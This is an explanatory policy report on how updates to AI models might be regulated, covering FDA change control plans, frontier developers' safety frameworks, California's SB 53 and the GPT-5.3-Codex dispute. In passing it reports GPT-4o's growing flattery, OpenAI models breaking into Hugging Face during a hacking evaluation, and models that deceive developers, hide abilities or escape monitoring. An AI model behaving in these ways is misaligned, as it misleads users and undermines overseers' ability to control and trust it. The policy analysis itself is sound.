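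Delay weakens deterrence further. California sued quickly, 118 days after OpenAI announced the break-in. The seven suits of November 2025 came about eighteen months after GPT-4o's launch and 195 days after the April update. By December 5, 2026, 589 days after that update, there was no reported judgment on whether OpenAI had been negligent. A developer working at GPT-4o's early pace would have made about eight more major updates in that time. A company also cares less about a payment that is years away. At an interest rate of 10%, a $10bn judgment in three years is equivalent to $7.5bn today, so the expected liability in the first example falls from $10m to $7.5m.

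Besides money, the eight states' attorneys general are seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court granted such an order, a lawsuit about past harm would produce a requirement for future updates. The judge would face a regulator's drafting problems, such as which tests to require and when to revise them, usually with a smaller technical staff. With nine state courts hearing similar claims, OpenAI could end up with several different sets of requirements for the same model.

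## How have both approaches worked in other industries?

A judge or legislator who has to write requirements for future updates can borrow from industries that already regulate them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI agree a plan with it for later changes before the product goes on sale, which is the closest working model of a pre-specified update protocol. Broad standards have a longer record, including two well-known failures: New Zealand's building code and British financial regulation before 2008.

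### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps retraining. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without seeking permission again.

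The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each change, how often it may happen, and whether it will reach every copy of the device or only those at some hospitals. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. The FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts.

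The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep the list of planned changes short and make each change specific enough to test. A manufacturer may plan to improve accuracy by retraining on new data, accept input from more makes of scanner, or tune the device for a group of patients it already serves. Every change has to keep the device within its intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays is changed so that it can also detect collapsed lungs, just as accurately. The manufacturer still has to apply for permission to add the feature.

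In Kaplow's terms, the plan turns a standard into a rule. The FDA has to judge whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the device will stay safe and effective, but it does this once, when it reviews the plan. After that, the manufacturer mainly has to establish whether a change is on the list and passed its tests. Each plan covers a single device, though, so that device's updates alone have to justify the effort of writing it.

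### One monitor, step by step

One of the FDA's examples is an intensive care monitor. Its AI model reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The FDA leaves the numbers in its example blank, so the numbers below are invented.

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer says it will retrain the model on more data. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the monitor detects, may drop by at most two percentage points from the original 90%. The protocol explains where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will keep test patients out of the training data, which parts of the model may change and how hospitals will hear about the update. The impact assessment must address the risk that a monitor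 with fewer alarms will miss a real emergency.

The FDA reviews all this along with the monitor and authorises both. Some months later the manufacturer retrains the model, and its sensitivity on the test patients is 89.5%. That is within two points of the original, but the protocol also has to allow for chance. Suppose the test contains 1,000 emergencies, and the old and new versions disagree on 5% of them. The manufacturer can then be 95% confident that the true loss of sensitivity is below 1.7 points, so the update passes. With only 300 emergencies, the loss could be as large as 2.6 points, and the same result would fail.

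If the update passes, the manufacturer changes the label, informs users, files its records and releases the update. If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and drops the change, though it may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The sensitivity limit is set relative to the original device. If each version could instead be two points worse than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without any version failing a test. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version.

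In a second version of the example, retraining unexpectedly enables the model to predict that a patient will become unstable, and the manufacturer wants to say so on the label. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation.

A manufacturer also has to apply again if it makes a planned change but departs from the agreed method. In the FDA's example, a company retrained its ventilator software as planned but had to score it against a different set of reference answers. Departing from the plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court to stop its sale.

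Amending the plan usually requires another application, and the FDA focuses its review on the changes. A device can have only one version of a plan in force at a time. In the webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stress that plans are optional and that manufacturers can still apply for each change separately. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, calls the guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for such plans, according to BioWorld's *AdvaMed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*.

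### How manufacturers have used the plans

Most manufacturers have not used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA published its final guidance nearly two years into that period, so use may have grown since. In 72% of cases, public documents included all four elements that the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

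Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. Uptake may be low because few devices change often enough to justify the work of writing a plan.

The study counted plans but didn't measure their effects on patients. One published case is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognise a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024. Under its plan, the maker added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly identifies) rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears) rose from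 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. The new version easily met the plan's requirement, which was only that it be no more than ten points worse than the old one.

Judging by a paper co-written by the maker's staff, the procedure worked as intended, but the benefit was small. The ten-point margin was also generous. With results this precise, a version five points worse could have met it, though it would still have had to pass the plan's separate minimum for overall accuracy. If the regulator accepts lenient pass marks, a plan will control risk only loosely.

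### Planned changes in the EU and in cars

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception in a few lines. A high-risk AI system, such as a medical device or software that screens job applicants, must go through a conformity assessment before sale, and again after any "substantial modification". A change doesn't count as one if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. (General-purpose models have separate duties under the Act.)

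*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might list a particular retraining run, or might write only that it will "improve performance over time", which would exempt almost any change. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so there may be no outsider to object to the vaguer version. These duties haven't taken effect yet, so nobody knows how the exception will work.

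European device law currently has no such exception, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* finds that the paperwork and cost of a fresh assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, even as patients and equipment do. The reform would add change control plans, but they could cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of the most innovative devices often can't foresee what they will need to change.

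Carmakers face a different arrangement under UN Regulation 156, which the United Nations' vehicle forum adopted in 2020. It doesn't require a list of future updates. A manufacturer must instead have a software update management system, a set of internal procedures that an approval authority audits and certifies for up to three years. (Scholars call this management-based regulation.)

Before each update, the manufacturer has to work out which vehicles and which other systems it will affect, and whether it changes anything covered by the vehicle's original approval. If it does, as a brake update might, the manufacturer goes back to the authority before release. If the update only redesigns the music menu, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the update. Regulated software carries an identification number, so an inspector can check which software a particular car is running. The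 car must also remain safe if an over-the-air update fails to install.

Regulation 156 handles unforeseen updates better than a fixed list does, because the manufacturer classifies each update individually. But this works because other regulations already set requirements for braking and steering. The authority knows what it approved, and engineers can usually tell whether an update affects the approved features. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars only since July 2024, which is too recent for good evidence on whether it has made updates safer.

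### New Zealand's leaking houses

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building bylaws with a national code that specified the results buildings had to achieve. Exterior walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness". A builder could follow an officially approved method, which inspectors had to accept, or convince the inspectors that another design would work as well.

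Many New Zealand builders turned to a Mediterranean style with smooth cladding, narrow eaves and no drainage gap behind the cladding, so rain that got in stayed there. From the late 1990s builders could also use untreated timber for wall frames, and it rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May argued that the affair happened largely because the new system gave builders and inspectors discretion but did too little to hold them accountable for the results.

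The legal form was part of the problem, because a code that listed permitted wall designs would probably have kept some of the untested cladding off the market. But much of the failure had other causes. Private certifiers, whom builders chose and paid, competed with local councils to approve buildings, and the national authority was slow to act on warnings. The detailed technical documents, which were the most rule-like part of the system, allowed the untreated timber. Apartment blocks in British Columbia had leaked in much the same way in the 1980s and 1990s under a more prescriptive code.

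New Zealand's remedy also suggests that weak checking was the larger cause. The Building Act of 2004 kept the performance-based code but introduced licences for builders and accreditation for the bodies that approve their work, and officials tightened the approved methods.

Liability didn't fill the gap, because water damage took years to show, and by then many developers had wound up the companies that built the houses. Owners sued the councils, which still had money. Meanwhile, builders had repeated the same mistakes in thousands of homes. A flawed AI update can reach far more people in a day, but its developer can withdraw it far more easily than builders can repair a house.

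### Britain's principles for banks

From the mid-2000s Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied more on eleven broad principles and less on its detailed rulebook. The principles required firms, for instance, to keep "adequate financial resources" and treat customers fairly. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in the first run on a large British bank in over a century. Eighteen months later the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

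In its own 2008 audit, the FSA found that too few people were supervising Northern Rock, that they hadn't pressed the bank about its dependence on short-term borrowing, and that their managers hadn't checked their work. The FSA had not seriously applied the principle. Detailed rules did no better, since the bank satisfied the capital rules and announced a higher dividend seven weeks before the run. Banks also failed in the United States, where regulators relied more heavily on rules.

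The vague wording still did some harm. Supervisors had to judge whether a bank's resources were "adequate", and they never did. A good numerical test of how long a bank could survive without new borrowing would have been harder to overlook. The FSA wrote stricter numerical requirements of this kind in 2009.

The legal scholar Julia Black reviewed the episode in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010). She distinguished the use of principles from the light supervision that accompanied it, and expected principles to remain in use despite their bad reputation. They did remain in use, and in 2023 the FSA's successor for consumer protection added a twelfth principle, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

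Principles did better against the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many borrowers who didn't need it or couldn't claim on it. In 2011 the banks argued in court that the FSA couldn't use its general principles to demand more than its specific rules did. They lost, and customers eventually received about £38 billion in compensation. As supporters of standards would predict, the principles covered conduct that the rules had missed, but the FSA applied them only after years of sales.

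The failures in New Zealand and Britain suggest that the effectiveness of a duty of reasonable care for AI updates would depend on who enforces it. New Zealand's certifiers relied on builders for business, much as outside assessors rely on AI companies for access. Britain's FSA had strong legal powers but seldom used them on Northern Rock before the bank failed.

### A change control plan for a frontier model

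A developer could write a plan for a frontier model along the FDA's lines. It might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Intensive care monitor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on more data of the same kind | Further training for style or accuracy, edits to the system prompt, repairs to the harness, reasoning effort within a tested range |
| Changes that need a new review | New medical claims or new groups of patients | A new base model, new kinds of tool, removal of a safeguard |
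| Tests | Detection and false alarms in patients whom the model has not seen | Hacking, weapons knowledge, deception and sycophancy, on the complete system at its highest effort setting |
| Pass mark | Sensitivity within two points of the original | No dangerous ability above a stated level, and safeguards that fail no more often than in the version first reviewed |
| Release | New label and notice to hospitals | A small share of users first, public notice, and stated conditions for going back to the old version |
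| Impact assessment | Whether fewer alarms would mean missed patients | How each change affects the others, including those already released |

The impact assessment would have been useful for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI would have had to consider the combined effect of its changes. Comparing each update with the version first reviewed would also catch a model that grew slightly more flattering each time, provided the tests covered flattery. Anthropic could still have lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, as long as the new setting was within the tested range. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt would clearly have been a breach.

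### Where the comparison breaks

The FDA relies heavily on a device's intended use. A monitor is meant to detect unstable patients, so a regulator can tell when an update adds a new use. People use a frontier model to write software, plan holidays and ask about their symptoms, so there is no similar line between existing and new uses. If every new ability needed a new application, as the collapsed-lung feature did, almost every training run would need one.

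A plan could instead set a limit on dangerous abilities, as the pass mark in the table does, and let the developer improve the model in any other respect. That is probably the best substitute, but it requires agreement on which abilities are dangerous and how much of each is too much. Abilities can also be hard to measure. Even METR, with inside access, could not say confidently how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

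Abilities that nobody predicted are harder still. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes how dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. The FDA's example of the monitor that learned to predict emergencies is a limited precedent, because it depends on the manufacturer wanting to advertise the ability. If the company had said nothing, the monitor would have kept sounding the same alarms, and nurses would have noticed no difference. Users of a frontier model can discover and use a new ability whatever the label says.

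A plan can partly allow for this by having testers look for new abilities after each round of training and requiring a new review if they find a serious one. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as serious, so the plan would need a standard for judging abilities that aren't on its list.

The performance of most medical devices is also easier to measure than that of a language model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a surgical risk calculator, which researchers could check against records of who died, with a language model that answers a medical question in a paragraph. Because there is no single correct paragraph, developers often use another AI model as a judge, and its verdicts can depend on how they phrase its instructions. In one audit of software that writes up doctors' appointments, changing only the judge's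 instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In an evaluation of advice on treating children, AI judges passed at least 89% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

A plan that relied on such a judge would have to fix the judge's model, instructions and scoring before any testing, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend. They also warn that a hidden set of test cases stops being independent once its results guide revisions. Fibresolve's maker used the same 300 patients for two versions, which is a modest risk, but a developer that made 26 changes a year and kept the versions that scored best would soon be fitting its product to those test cases.

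Rare disasters are also harder to rule out statistically. If a model fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts with no failures. If a million people a week then made the same dangerous request, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still mean about 100 failures a week. The calculation also covers only the kinds of request that the testers tried.

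Amending the plan would also be a problem. If a regulator took three months to approve a revision, a product changing as fast as Claude Code did would have six or seven more updates ready by the time the regulator decided. The developer would have to hold back any updates that depended on the revision, or write its original plan so broadly that it seldom needed revising.

The FDA now faces some of these difficulties itself, as more medical devices run on generative AI. The model in a device may belong to another company, which can update it without the device maker's involvement. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on these devices. Its options for controlling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change, and include change control plans, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory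 Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports. Lenz notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA's paper contains 26 questions but doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it suggests. Lenz thinks the ideas for controls after release may need new legislation.

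## What happens when developers write their own rules?

Developers of frontier models write and approve their own safety frameworks. Medical device makers write a comparable document, the change control plan, but need the FDA to approve it. For years, a frontier developer could abandon its framework without breaking any law. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so much of what the law requires of a company's updates now depends on how the company words its own framework.

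### When does an update need fresh testing?

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concern severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. They barely apply to faults like GPT-4o's flattery or Claude Code's lapses. The three companies differ in how they decide when to reassess a changed model for severe dangers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, combines a regular schedule with the company's own judgment. Under the policy, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of deciding that a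 model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" in either case.

Anthropic compares a new model with those it has analysed, not just with the previous version, so a series of small gains can add up to a significant one. But the trigger for a public release depends on the model's capability. If Anthropic loosened a safeguard or put an old model into a better harness, it would not have to produce a separate analysis. It promises to report noteworthy changes in its precautions, generally in the next regular report, which could be six months away.

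The triggers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include new models, significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, and minor updates that turn out to add an unexpected amount of capability. In May 2026, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Under this framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, but this wording does not require it to.

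The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Three to six months have passed, or a model is significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment, or an unexpected jump in capability | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities |
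| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety councils |
| **How the framework changes** | The board approves changes, and the company publishes them by the day they take effect. | The legal department oversees changes, a board committee sees the material ones, and the company publishes those within 30 days. | The company revises it, within California's limits on timing and publication. |

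In each case the people who decide whether an update is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it. Anthropic has one extra check, which applies when it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models are just as risky. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, must then both approve the report.

A trigger that relies on judgment can still work quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, after a few days of tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on test results and experts' assessments. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026)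 reports that the company then paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a further requirement that a model be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. Anyone can tell whether a model is about to move to the next stage, so the trigger for review works like a rule, although the reviewers still apply a standard. A new version would pass through every stage, but an edit to a public model's system prompt might not trigger a review.

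### The triggers that companies gave up

Developers used to set numerical triggers for new tests in their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to allow for better fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI chose a twofold increase in the beta version of its first framework, released that December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, these thresholds would have called for six tests by OpenAI, three by Anthropic and two by Google DeepMind, and nobody seems to have known which threshold was right.

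All three have since dropped these multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework omits its multiple, and Google DeepMind's later versions omit the sixfold figure. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in October 2024 but loosened the three-month schedule, saying it would test again once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. It dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026 and now says AI is developing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

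The companies had good reason to drop the multiples, because compute tracks capability poorly. But outsiders lost a threshold they could have checked. An auditor with access to the training records could have established, at least roughly, whether effective compute had grown fourfold. To dispute a claim that a model is not "significantly more capable", the auditor would have to test the model and then argue about what "significantly" means.

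The February 24, 2026 change went well beyond triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and how Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

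Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay if it meets two conditions: it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate research on the scale the policy describes, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second condition is hard to meet because a company seldom has clear evidence of what its rivals are about to finish.

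The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic changed its policy less than two months after California began to enforce safety frameworks, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused the change. The policy is voluntary, and the company gives a different reason.

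### How California makes a framework binding

SB 53 was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500m. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, so even a large developer may have many models that the law does not cover.

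California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. It doesn't set a minimum for any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

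The central provision for updates is the transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card it would probably have published anyway.

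The section does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report, so each developer writes its own test for when to report.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its SB 53 framework, contains no such test. The closest passage describes when the company will update its reports on models covered by EU law, such as when further post-training materially changes what a model can do. A regulator could ask whether this satisfies the statute. Even if it does, California has little to hold OpenAI to if the company releases its next update without a report.

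Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations separate from its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. It published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy therefore does not automatically breach the duty to follow the framework. It could still be illegal if it made the company's public statements untrue, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

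A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore weaken its framework on March 1, release an update on March 2 that the old version would have blocked, and publish the change on March 31. It would meet the deadline, but for a month outsiders would be comparing the update with a framework that no longer applied. A court would have to decide whether the developer had misled them in the meantime. Anthropic's practice of publishing changes by the day they take effect would prevent this if it extended to its legal framework. OpenAI promises only to publish changes within the 30 days.

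Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement or fails to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue. To meet opponents' objections, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10m in an earlier version of the bill and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

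A $1m fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If the developer in the earlier example had a framework that required the $30m monitoring system, it would save money by not buying the system, even if it was certain to be caught, unless a court counted at least 30 violations. The penalty section does not explain how to count them. The fine alone is too small to deter a costly breach, though a company may care more about the publicity and about what the Attorney General could find during a lawsuit.

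### What New York and Illinois add

Two more states have copied the basic design. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1m for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

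Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California took out a similar requirement, and Illinois is the first state to adopt one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus forming around published frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

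An audit makes the wording of a framework more important. An auditor can look for the results if a developer has promised to run a named test before each new version, but can only give a second opinion about what was appropriate if the developer has promised to test "where appropriate". None of the three states' laws is likely to change much for a developer that has promised very little.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

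The first public argument about whether a company had broken its framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks.

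A model had to pass all three of OpenAI's tests before it could count as High. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough to qualify. The new model did no better on a set of professional hacking puzzles, and scored 90% on a test of attacking web applications, up from 87%. But it was the first to pass every threshold, including those on OpenAI's own simulated networks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in the High category, but put it there as a precaution because it couldn't rule the possibility out.

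*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These were intended to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own commitments, which SB 53 had just made binding.

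OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. By OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

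Critics objected to both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

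OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't tell whether the model had reached the High level for hacking, so it assumed that it had. It couldn't measure autonomy definitively either, but it accepted the favourable result. There may be good technical reasons for the difference, since the model had passed every hacking threshold, while the autonomy tests had come out negative. Still, a company that applied the cautious approach to both would probably have added the safeguards.

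The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or settlement on the allegation has been reported since. Without a court decision on whose reading was right, the next developer with an ambiguous framework has no precedent to follow.

### Did the self-written rule give certainty?

OpenAI knew how it interpreted its own framework, but outsiders learned of the autonomy condition only after the model's release. For the public, then, the framework worked like one of Kaplow's standards, except that the company, rather than an agency or a court, decided what it required.

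The framework did not make clear whether the safeguards depended on autonomy, though one more sentence would easily have settled this. Determining whether the model had long-range autonomy was a scientific problem, and better drafting would not have produced a reliable test. A government agency would have faced the same scientific problem, but it would have been more likely to avoid the ambiguity, because a public consultation gives critics a chance to ask what a sentence means before anyone relies on it.

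Anthropic had a smaller problem of this kind under its first policy. It replaced the policy's specified autonomy tests with tasks it thought were better, and later conceded that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The new tasks may well have been better, but a framework does little to constrain a developer that can substitute a better test whenever it finds one.

In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If a California court read a developer's framework the same way, the developer would gain nothing from unclear wording and would have a reason to ask outsiders to look for gaps. The argument is limited because SB 53 creates a duty to the state, not a contract, and courts tend to read penal provisions narrowly.

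OpenAI has since reduced its exposure more simply, by making less specific commitments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, describes three tiers of hacking ability but promises only "appropriate" safeguards, without specifying which ones each tier requires. The company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It still has the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as covering practices that can go beyond the law. If a model like GPT-5.3-Codex came out today, the Midas Project could make the same complaint about the Preparedness Framework, but would find it harder to identify a breach of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI has chosen for SB 53.

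### Updates that never leave the company

A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, means making the model available to a third party. A new or substantially modified version needs no report if only the company's own staff use it. A company could use a much stronger model to write its code and run its research for five months, and the public would have no legal right to a report until the model was released.

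Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, and frontier developers with revenue below $500m don't have to send them. Because each summary covers a period of time, the developer need not discuss any particular update in it.

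Incidents inside a company are also largely exempt. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm, such as a death or an injury from a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurred during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

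KQED explains that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53 because it hurt nobody. KQED also reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is less certain, because the exemption concerns evaluations designed to draw out deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. But even if the exemption did not apply, prosecutors would have to prove that the models had deceived OpenAI and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, so the company had a strong case for not reporting the break-in.

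Lawmakers chose these limits. According to the committee, the amendments made in response to the bill's opponents included narrowing the definitions of some incidents to cover only those that cause harm, and keeping internal risk assessments from public view. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI,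 thought such requirements might be necessary but warned that they could act as a "moat" that protects large developers from smaller rivals. Applying the new duties only to companies above the $500m threshold would remove much of that problem.

### The price of a precise promise

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks but sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, so precise promises are riskier than vague ones. Suppose two developers each skip a safety test on five updates in a year. The first had promised to run that test before every update, so its records prove five violations and it faces up to $5m in penalties. The second had promised to test "where appropriate". If the Attorney General has a one in ten chance of proving each violation, the second developer's expected penalty is at most $0.5m, up to $4.5m less for the same conduct.

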